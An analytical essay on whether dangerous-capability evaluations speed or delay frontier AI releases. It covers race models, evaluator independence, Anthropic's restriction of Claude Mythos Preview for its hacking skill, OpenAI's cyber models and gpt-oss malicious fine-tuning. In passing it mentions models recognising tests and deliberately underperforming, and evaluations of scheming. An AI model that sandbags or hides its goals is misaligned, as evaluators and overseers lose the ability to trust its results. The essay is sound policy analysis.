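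Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States revived its delayed satellite project and reached orbit four months later. Secrecy can also intensify a race, as it did with intercontinental missiles. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted of "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans had built 40 missiles by 1961, when they learned that the Soviets had four. These cases show that both effects are possible, but because they were chosen as illustrations, they provide little evidence about which effect is more common.

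### A worked illustration: a lead of three months, then two weeks

Suppose a full testing programme takes 16 weeks, and each week of testing removes an equal share of the risk and delays the launch by a week. Two companies are competing, both know the size of the gap between them, and the first to launch takes the whole prize. Under the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, the number of weeks the leader can test is then its lead in weeks divided by enmity, up to the full 16.

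| Leader's lead | Testing at e = 1 | Chance of disaster | Testing at e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months (13 weeks) | 13 weeks | 19% | 16 weeks | 0% |
| Two weeks | 2 weeks | 88% | 4 weeks | 75% |

The rival's temptation to overtake limits how long the leader can test. With a lead of two weeks and enmity of 0.5, if the leader tests for four weeks, the rival can win by testing for just under two. The rival's AI would then have about a 12.5% chance of working. If the rival lets the leader win, the leader's AI has a 25% chance of working, but that success is worth half as much to the rival as its own would be. That also comes to 12.5%, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader tested for five weeks, the rival would do better to overtake by testing for just under three.

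Learning the size of a lead is dangerous here only if the race turns out to be close. A leader that had expected to finish all 16 weeks might abandon 12 of them on learning that its lead was two weeks. Learning that a supposed two-week lead was really three months would have the reverse effect.

The percentages are artificial, because the model assumes that a company that does no testing is certain to cause a disaster. Its other questionable assumption is that the first company to launch takes everything. In the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues, if two companies test equally, the one with a two-week lead wins 68% of the time when m is 6 but only 53% when m is 1. A company therefore gains much less by cutting safety to protect its lead when m is 1. Ordinary model releases look more like that case, because customers can use several companies' models and switch when a better one appears. A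 company that expected its next model to give it a lasting lead would behave more like one in the case where m is 6.

### Evidence on how rivals respond

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simplified race. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and unsafe choices made this more likely. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

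The data didn't support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. People chose the unsafe option about as often at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. A later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people showed that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, with nearly double the odds in the fullest statistical model. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

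The study therefore gives stronger support to the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking than to the claim in its title. Fernández Domingos and Han also didn't test the effect of publishing, because they didn't compare these players with others who couldn't see their opponent's progress.

One reason publishing might help is that rivals meet again and again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Racing makes profits grow faster but adds this risk. Both firms do better by keeping pace with safety research when:

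λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the effective rate of disaster if the firms race, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of their top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both race. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety research runs at half the firms' top speed, the two firms together do better with restraint once the risk of disaster reaches about 10% a year.

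Each firm might still be tempted to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, restraint is the only one when the danger is high, and either can persist in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Publishing test results for unreleased models would let rivals react sooner.

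This is compatible with the earlier race models, which describe a single race where knowing the gap helps a team decide how much safety to give up. In a long relationship, knowing the gap helps each side check that the other is keeping its word. AI companies are in a long relationship, which favours publishing, but the argument for restraint also requires them to fear a disaster that would hurt them. They have less reason to hold back if the harm would fall mostly on hospitals or strangers.

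Another limit on the argument comes from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deciding whether to use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In the model, when the states are only moderately hostile or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so learning that it is far behind doesn't make it rush.

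### A passed test as permission to launch

If tests miss dangers and the people who could stop a launch treat a pass as sufficient evidence of safety, they may allow the sale of a model they would have held back if it had not been tested.

There is good reason to doubt that passing an evaluation is enough. A researcher writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that developers overstate the reliability of their checks on whether models behave as intended. Models can probably tell when they are being tested, which adds to the familiar problems of evaluators failing to draw out a model's full abilities and models deliberately underperforming. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, warned that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play" in companies' promises to act when a model crosses a threshold.

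Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, showed how quickly thin testing can fail. They placed dangers on a scale of severity from 0 to 10 and gave the tests a detection rate at each point. The estimate of a model's danger is the most severe ability that any test detects. The chance that the tests miss a model that has crossed a threshold is:

e^(−total detection rate between the threshold and the model's true level)

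Suppose the threshold is at 5 and the model's true level is 10. With a detection rate of 0.5 at every level, the total from 5 to 10 is 2.5 and the chance of missing the crossing is 8%. If the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for harder tests, the total is 0.9 and the chance of missing the crossing is 41%.

Bova and colleagues argue that competition produces this gap. Companies gain by launching first, so testers have to finish before a rival is expected to release. Investment in new tests shrinks as the rewards from new models grow. Early tests work for a while, so estimates of danger look accurate. Bova and colleagues warn that this could persuade people that the dangers are well understood just as models become too advanced for the tests. They also describe motivated reasoning near a deadline, when staff dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and spend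 the remaining time justifying the dismissal.

Bova and colleagues invented the numbers for illustration and built the fall in testing into their simulation. They acknowledge that detection rates are hard to estimate from real evaluations. Their model also starts with competition, which weakens testing, so the pressure to launch exists before anyone passes a test. Passing a test matters only if it removes an obstacle that would otherwise have remained.

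Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, believes that AI companies should face a much larger obstacle. He has attacked evaluations for reversing the burden of proof, because companies may carry on until a third party shows that a model is dangerous, when they should have to show that their research won't kill everyone. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) also accuses most AI policy organisations of worrying too much about respectability.

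A reply to him points out that the burden already falls on people who want new regulation. American drug makers didn't have to prove that their products worked until 1962, after a public scandal and decades of weaker rules. Testing would have reversed the burden only if companies had previously needed to prove safety, and in most places they didn't. Testing could still do harm later, if politicians concluded from a passed test that stricter rules were unnecessary.

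Leicht worries instead that false alarms will undermine later warnings. Companies sometimes release a model despite alarming test results, and nothing bad happens. Opponents of regulation can then cite that case to dismiss the next warning. Leicht suggests that each evaluation should lead to a recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release, so that outsiders can tell whether a warning was a false alarm. Without these recommendations, companies launch models whether they pass or fail, and testing becomes a formality.

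### Evaluators who depend on developers

Alfour criticises the evaluators most strongly. Developers decide whether outside evaluators get access to a model, when they get it, and what they may disclose. An evaluator that criticises a company may lose the access its work depends on. He concludes that evaluators protect the companies' reputations and draw money and talent away from campaigns for binding rules, which leaves companies free to launch models.

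Evaluators do depend on the companies they examine. METR's chief executive once told an interviewer that she wouldn't describe the group's work up to then as meaningful oversight. Confidentiality agreements had left it without formal permission to alert anyone to a concern. Senior staff at several evaluation organisations have worked at the companies they examine. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, recruited a chief technology officer and a chief scientist who had each held senior posts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or both.

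The argument lacks evidence that dependence changes what evaluators report or which laws they support. Alfour has heard from unnamed insiders that they can't criticise companies in public, but he gives no example of an altered report or of an evaluator opposing a particular regulation. He also wrote that he knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, postponed or constrained. That suggests evaluators have been weak, but if they had no effect on releases, they didn't speed them up either. Alfour also has a stake in the argument, since he recommends that donors fund ControlAI instead.

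One of his readers replied that a legislature can more easily require testing if competent evaluators already exist, because the law then only has to make companies work with them. Others pointed out that binding rules exist: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, and California and New York have passed AI safety laws. Another compared the movement of staff to banking, where regulators hire from the industry because few other people understand it. A more sympathetic reader thought that evaluators from the same social circle as the developers would share their blind spots, and wanted some with no ties to the developers.

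Evaluators may also have an incentive to exaggerate dangers. Leicht notes that some of the donors who fund evaluators also fund policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluation, so frightening findings could bring the evaluators more work. To address this, Leicht proposes treating evaluators as contractors and letting other people decide when companies must hire them. But evaluators would still have a reason to understate dangers if the developer chose the contractor and set the terms of access, because they could fear losing that access.

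### How findings can delay a release or buy time

The cases for and against dangerous-capability research both assume that people act on the results. Findings can hold up a launch, as Amazon's test and Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview both showed. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes extending that effect to the whole industry. Whenever one developer discovered a sufficiently dangerous capability, all developers would pause certain research and development until they had analysed it and put adequate precautions in place. Tests would be needed to trigger the pause. But companies would have to report findings that stop their own work, which gives them a reason not to look very hard.

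Christiano made the best-known argument for publishing. He believed that sharing information about what language models could do would substantially reduce risk, even if it attracted more investment. His main reason was that officials and the public know much less about models' strengths than the engineers who build them, so a clear result changes their views more. Many of those engineers are also already working as fast as they can. He also expected developers to take better precautions, such as protecting model weights more carefully, if they stopped underestimating their own systems. He estimated that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress, but called this a wild guess.

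Part of his case was that slower progress later would partly offset an acceleration now. He estimated that if improving software agents built on language models sped up AI by one day, it would slow AI by about half a day later, because it would use up easy improvements. He also thought a day for safety research would be worth about twice as much later, when researchers would have more capable systems to study, so the half day gained later would roughly make up for the day lost now. This result is sensitive to the half-day estimate. He was open to anything from 0 to 0.9 of a day, and at zero no time gained later would offset the lost day.

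Christiano was relaxed about agents partly because they broke tasks into steps that people could read. One critic replied that developers would probably train models on whole tasks instead, which would make the models' work harder to follow. The argument for informing outsiders doesn't depend on that prediction. A stronger objection is that detailed disclosures, such as internal performance measures, could show competitors which research was working and help them raise money. This is another reason to publish results but keep methods confidential, as Bowen and colleagues proposed.

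Governments may also ignore the warning. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report which found that many tests of scheming, meaning a model's secret pursuit of its own goals, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, used the report to dismiss such evaluations as "designed to grab headlines". A weak study can therefore make officials less willing to believe the next one, and published findings are more useful as warnings when they include the comparisons that sceptics will ask for.

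Defenders gain most directly. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race between defenders who patch software flaws and attackers who exploit them. Attackers have a shorter path than defenders, and once a patch ships they can also work backwards from it to the flaw. Damage falls as users install the patch, but if 10% of users install it each round, an attack three rounds after release still does 70% of the original damage.

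If attackers and defenders both get a stronger model, both speed up, but attackers still have the shorter path. Giving it to defenders first lets them work with the new model while attackers have the old one. Across the range of estimates that Landolt and colleagues tried, this left defenders better off than either immediate public release or withholding the model from everyone, and it was also the best choice for the developer. Those estimates came from a panel of language models standing in for human experts, and the benefit would vanish if a leak or a rival's launch gave attackers an equally strong model. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release, which gives the idea some support. Anthropic could plan for that kind of head start only because its researchers had found the model's hacking skill.

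### Separating the research from commercial pressure

Competition can speed up a release even without research on dangerous capabilities. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how one company can improve its expected place in the race by cutting its spending on safety, security and impact evaluation, which leads its rivals to cut theirs to recover lost ground. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the drive to race into impatience for future gains, the fact that a company's rivals share the danger it creates, and the contest to be first. A published test result mainly affects the contest, because it changes what rivals believe about their positions. The other two would push a company forward even if nobody published anything.

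The four arguments therefore make different predictions.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would separate it from commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal something valuable | Earlier release of the ability that was tested | Plans that cite the test result, for an ability that no customer had requested |
| Rivals learn that they are behind | Earlier launches by rivals; no change to the publisher's own date | Rivals that speed up after a report on a model that nobody can buy |
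| A passed test becomes permission | Earlier launches where someone would otherwise have objected | Managers who drop their objections after a pass, and launches that wait when tests run late |
| Evaluators defend the arrangement | Softer reports and weaker rules, with no particular launch brought forward | Harsher findings about the same model from evaluators with a legal right of access than from those the company invited |

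Some of this research should spread knowledge without speeding deployment. A report that a model can help with a weapon that has no lawful market gives companies little reason to launch sooner, although it may interest governments and criminals. Publishing a result once customers have the model adds even less pressure. The argument that research speeds release is strongest when the research shows that an unreleased model has a profitable skill.

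Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. If published findings had spurred rivals on, their work on similar models should have begun or sped up after the announcement. But Axios reported that month that OpenAI was already preparing a comparable model for selected companies. Since training a leading model takes months, OpenAI must have started before it could read Anthropic's findings. The announcement might still have changed when OpenAI launched its model or which companies got access, but only OpenAI's plans from before and after April could settle that.

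## What developers did after finding a dangerous capability

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a developer finding a dangerous capability in its own model and holding the model back because of it. Nine weeks later, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. Whether the finding slowed or hastened that release depends on what Anthropic did in between and what its rivals were already building.

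### How Anthropic found the hacking skill

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's published assessment of the model, describes a 24-hour review of its behaviour before staff could use it widely. Anthropic held the review, its first of this kind, to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. The model passed, and Anthropic gave staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026.

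Anthropic's usual hacking tests were too easy for Mythos Preview. Cybench consists of puzzles that require breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the puzzles that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best.

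Those scores suggest steady progress, but the gap was far wider when researchers asked the models to build attacks. They gave each model a set of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and told it to turn them into an exploit that would run an attacker's code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview did this 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had managed it twice in several hundred attempts. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets. Opus 4.6 reached the third of five severity levels only once and never went higher.

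The Firefox test was easier than a real attack because the researchers had removed some defences, including the barrier that normally confines a hijacked browser process. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs. When the researchers removed them and reran the test, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across the two versions of the test, it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

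The researchers also looked for flaws that nobody knew about. They gave the model an isolated computer containing a program's source code, told it to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker on the internet crash any machine running the system. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost under $20,000. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This is a striking sign of uplift, but it is only an anecdote, because nobody recorded how often such requests failed or what the same engineers could have done with an older model.

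One group of outside testers gave Claude Mythos Preview a simulated company network that would take an expert more than ten hours to attack, and it was the first model to complete the attack. It failed on a simulation of industrial control equipment, and it found no new way out of a well-configured, up-to-date sandbox. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In AISI's tests, the model took over an entire simulated network, which required a 32-step attack, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-defended target.

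### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after its staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it offered the model to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. The partners agreed to use the model only for cybersecurity.

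Anthropic's classifiers monitored the partners' requests for signs of misuse but didn't block any, because defenders need to do many of the things that attackers do. The partners therefore had a less restricted model than the public would get, and the main protection was Anthropic's choice of partners.

The case for waiting was that most of the flaws had not been fixed. Carlini and colleagues reported that over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found still had no patch. Human specialists checked each serious report before Anthropic sent it on, to avoid overwhelming the volunteers who maintain much of this software. A general release in April would have let attackers look for the same flaws before they were patched. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might have the advantage at first if developers released such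 models carelessly.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction, and Anthropic judged catastrophic risk from the model to be low overall. Managers gave up sales that the policy would have allowed because of what the company's hacking tests found, which is good evidence that research can slow a release. Because no rule required the restriction, no rule determined when it should end. Anthropic promised to develop safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and to try them first on a less capable model, but its announcement set no measurable standard for them.

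Some outsiders supported the decision. The software developer Willison (2026) backed it on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, described it as the first time since GPT-2 that a developer had initially kept a model from the public entirely, and expected chaos if anyone with a credit card could have used the model.

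### The dispute over "fear-based marketing"

On a podcast in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell "a bomb shelter for $100 million", but only to chosen customers. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also reports his view that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify it.

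His price was wrong. Anthropic was giving partners up to $100 million in usage credits, not charging them that much, and they would start paying only after the credits ran out. Anthropic also didn't obviously need the publicity. Its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and a model with about 50 customers can't have contributed much of that increase.

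The warning could have been both good advertising and largely true, and some of the evidence that it was largely true comes from Altman's own company. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in late April, finished AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). With only ten attempts each, a difference of one does not show which model is better. Epoch AI notes that sceptics have cited the two models' similar benchmark results to argue that Anthropic exaggerated. The similarity could equally mean that both models were dangerous, and AISI had seen no model finish the attack before Mythos Preview.

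The companies disagreed less about what the models could do than about who should have them. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and gave vetted defenders a version with fewer. Anthropic kept its model from the public. Altman accepted that some very dangerous models would need a different kind of release, but said OpenAI would lean towards wider access, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, a Romanian report of the interview. His criticism that Anthropic had too much power over who could defend themselves is serious, and it would apply even if every claim about the model's abilities were correct.

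### Whether OpenAI was responding or already on its way

OpenAI announced a model for vetted defenders one week after Anthropic did. Anthropic's findings are unlikely to have been the cause, given the dates before April.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Releases GPT-5.3-Codex and starts a vetted-access programme for cybersecurity | |
| 24 February | | Opens Mythos Preview to staff |
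| 7 April | | Announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 14 April | Offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders | |
| 30 April | Altman says that GPT-5.5-Cyber will reach critical defenders within days | |
| 7 May | Opens a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber | |
| 9 June | | Releases Fable 5 to the public |

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) launched the February programme, which already offered more permissive models to invited security teams. It justified the programme by predicting that many models with strong hacking skills would soon be widely available. OpenAI had therefore decided to sell this ability to selected customers 19 days before Anthropic's own staff could widely use Mythos Preview.

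The announcement on 14 April could still have been a hurried reply to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which came a week earlier. GPT-5.4-Cyber was an existing model that OpenAI had trained further to refuse fewer security requests, which takes much less time than building a new one. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which seems to refer to Anthropic. But in the same announcement OpenAI widened its February programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and described the new model as preparation for stronger ones due within months. The rivalry may have affected the date and the wording, but OpenAI would have released the product anyway.

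Altman announced GPT‑5.5‑Cyber in a post that Neowin (2026) reproduced, and a preview opened a week later for people who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company meant the new model to be more willing to hack than GPT‑5.5, but not much more capable. The preview therefore let more people use an existing ability without refusals. The strongest sign of a race would be OpenAI skipping a test or moving a date to match Anthropic, and no public evidence shows that it did either.

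The February launch also shows that a similar finding can lead to a very different decision. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI made the same case to Fortune (2026) for its model's defensive value that Anthropic later made for its own, but it reached the opposite conclusion about access. Without "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks, OpenAI released it with its strongest cyber safeguards so far. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes one of these safeguards, a set of classifiers that sent the riskiest requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. Four months later, Anthropic used the same approach to put its own powerful model on sale.

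### From restriction to general release in 63 days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, 63 days after it restricted Mythos Preview and 105 days after staff began using that model. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model. Partners who had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, while Fable 5 came with classifiers that passed risky requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

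In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". She also said it had wanted to make the model generally available "in a safe manner as soon as we could". Safety and speed are compatible goals, but a company that wants to release as soon as possible has a reason to judge its own safeguards generously.

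Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after its statement of 2 June that it knew of no developer with adequate safeguards. Penn told Axios that the model had first gone through internal red-teaming and outside adversarial testing. Safeguards of that kind take more than a week to build and test, so much of the work must have been under way when Anthropic published the statement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Penn as saying that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so the classifiers would also divert some harmless scientific and security questions. Anthropic seems to have shortened the wait by blocking too much, and planned to make the classifiers more precise later. This makes an early launch partly a burden on legitimate researchers, which is better than leaving more people open to attack.

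There were commercial reasons to hurry too. Nolan points out that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, the company's next most advanced model, and GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking ability, had been on sale since April. Any of these could have influenced the date, but no published document connects them to it. A disaster would also have badly hurt a company preparing to list its shares.

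The hacking results explain the original restriction better than price does. Cheng and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview's ability to assemble complete attacks from separate flaws had worried them most in testing, and an expensive model can still be sold at a high price to anyone who wants it. Price may also have contributed. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent and $125 per million received, while Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. If those prices reflected the cost of running the models, Mythos Preview would have been awkward to sell to everybody, and some of the 63 days may have been a wait for a cheaper model.

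Later events give some support to the argument that tests speed release by revealing something valuable. In April Anthropic promised that security professionals would be able to apply for exemptions from its future safeguards. By 6 October this had grown into a programme with three levels of access, one of which included the Glasswing partners. Within six months, an ability that Anthropic had treated as an emergency had become a regular service. But its researchers' tests didn't create the demand, since OpenAI was already selling something similar, and the public still got the model without the hacking skill.

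Without the tests, Anthropic would probably have made Mythos Preview generally available in April, as it had done with every earlier model for which it had published a system card. If so, the research delayed a public launch by about two months and removed a dangerous capability from the public version. Neither effect fits the claim that this research speeds deployment.

### Claude Opus 4: an uncertain result and an immediate release

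A year earlier, Anthropic had made a less dramatic finding and had not delayed. It released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections that it had never applied to a model before. The company's rules required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

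Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could help people obtain biological weapons, but its testers could no longer rule this out, as they had for every previous model. In one trial, people who wrote plans for obtaining such weapons scored about two and a half times as high with the model as people who had only the internet. The effect was large, but written plans are weaker evidence than success in a laboratory. Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections while it continued to study the question. These included classifiers that blocked a narrow range of requests about biological weapons, and tighter security to make the model's weights harder to steal. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, was released on the same day under the ordinary rules.

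This partly answers Alfour's complaint that developers may carry on until somebody proves that a model is dangerous. In this case, doubt about whether the model was dangerous was enough to trigger the stricter treatment but not to stop the sale, and the protections made the sale easier to defend. Anthropic could launch on time because it had built the classifiers before it needed them. A developer that starts work on safeguards only after an alarming result has to choose between delaying the release and releasing the model unprotected.

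The case also supports the claim that tests work as permission, but only in its mildest form. No one has shown that the biological tests brought the launch forward. The tests determined which safeguards Anthropic would attach to a launch it already intended to make.

### gpt-oss: training for misuse to decide whether to publish

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the clearest case of a developer using deliberately dangerous research to support a release. On 5 August 2025, the company published the weights of two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Because anyone could train the models to be harmful once the weights were public, OpenAI's researchers did what they thought a well-resourced attacker would do before the release.

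They called the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the larger model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles in an environment where it could write and run code. They then compared the results with those of other developers' open-weight models and of OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both areas.

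The deliberately harmful gpt-oss did worse than o3. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models, but the researchers judged that it didn't advance the frontier much. They wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The method suits the decision well. OpenAI was about to give everyone the means to produce a harmful version, so a leak of its own would have added little risk, provided the release went ahead. The method also gave OpenAI information that a refusal test couldn't have. If the trained model had crossed the "High" threshold, the company would have had a strong reason, by its own standards, to withhold the weights.

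The conclusion has two weaknesses. First, like any capability test, this one gives only a lower bound, and nobody can recall the weights if someone later gets more out of the model with a better method. Second, comparing each model with those already available makes it easy to approve a series of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, that add up to a large increase in danger without any single one looking irresponsible.

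The study probably made this release easier to approve, but Altman had already said in the spring of 2025 that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model. On 11 July he postponed the launch to allow more safety tests, so the tests delayed the release by a few weeks before they gave OpenAI a justification for it. A developer that skipped them could have published sooner, and several makers of open models release weights without any comparable study. Of these cases, gpt-oss best supports the argument about permission, because a good result removed an objection that might otherwise have kept the weights private for longer.

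### Whether any developer has withheld a model for good

In none of the announced cases did a developer permanently withhold both a frontier model it found too dangerous and everything of similar ability. Mythos Preview comes closest. Anthropic said in April that it didn't plan to make the model generally available, so the model itself could be considered permanently withheld. But its successor, Fable 5, gave the public nearly all of the same ability within 63 days, except in the areas that the classifiers covered.

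Developers restrict the hazardous skill for longer than the rest of the model. In October 2026, Anthropic still offered its most permissive hacking access only to qualifying professionals. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5-Cyber for a small group, though it expected to broaden access as its methods for checking identities and monitoring misuse improved. Both companies can now sell a model while withholding the capability that worried them from most customers, so they give up less revenue by being cautious. This also makes them less likely to refuse permanently to release a model, since managers no longer have to choose between releasing all of it and releasing none.

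That could change if the worry were about the model's own behaviour, because a classifier that blocks hacking requests does little to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most capable internal models could be safely released. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that proposals in the debate at these companies range from keeping future models for internal use to not training new ones. Neither company has announced that it will permanently withhold a particular model.

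### The cases side by side

The table shows the number of days from the first public restriction to general release. The number is zero when the restriction was a safeguard released with the model.

| Model | Finding | First restriction | Days to wide release | Stated reason for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Testers could not rule out significant help with weapons such as biological ones | Stricter safeguards and security at launch | 0 | The new protections covered the possible risk |
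| gpt-oss, August 2025 | A version trained for misuse did worse than o3 | Postponement for more safety tests | 25 | The weights would add little to existing risk |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI treated it as "High" for cybersecurity, without proof that it could automate attacks | Classifiers that sent risky requests to a weaker model | 0 | Safeguards would limit misuse while defenders gained |
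| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software by itself | Access for about 50 organisations | 63, through Fable 5 | Anthropic had more confidence in its safeguards |

Four cases from two companies are too few to support a general rule. The numbers are also less comparable than they look in one column, and averaging them would be meaningless. The 25 days for gpt-oss were a delay to a launch that OpenAI had already scheduled, while the 63 days for Mythos Preview ended with the release of a different model.

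The table also includes only cases that companies chose to announce, so it would miss a model that a developer had tested and quietly abandoned. Even the stated reasons come from companies with an interest in appearing careful, and only their internal records could show which considerations were decisive. Nolan recalls that a data leak exposed Mythos Preview in March, and without the leak Anthropic might never have announced the model in April as it did.

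There is also no comparison group of equally capable models that nobody examined for dangerous abilities, because the leading developers examine all of theirs. The closest substitute is GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking skill to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and was released to the public about two weeks after Anthropic restricted that model. This comparison shows how much the response to a finding depends on the company, but not what either company would have done without a finding.

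## Company release rules and the pressures on them

Anthropic and OpenAI both published rules for responding to dangerous findings before they discovered how well their newest models could hack. Such rules, known as a frontier safety framework, let a company choose its response while it has no finished model ready to sell. METR developed the idea in early 2023 with advice from Christiano and others. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, calls it an if-then commitment. If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company must have specified protections in place or stop making its models more capable until it does. People who think dangerous AI is far off can accept such a rule because it won't restrict them if they are right.

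### How a framework works

A framework has a threshold, a test, a required safeguard, someone who decides and, usually, an exception. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger. For example, a model reaches Critical in hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

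OpenAI runs automated tests on each new frontier model and decides in advance which scores suggest that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, uses the scores as evidence but isn't bound by them, and it can ask for deeper study, such as red-teaming. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it.

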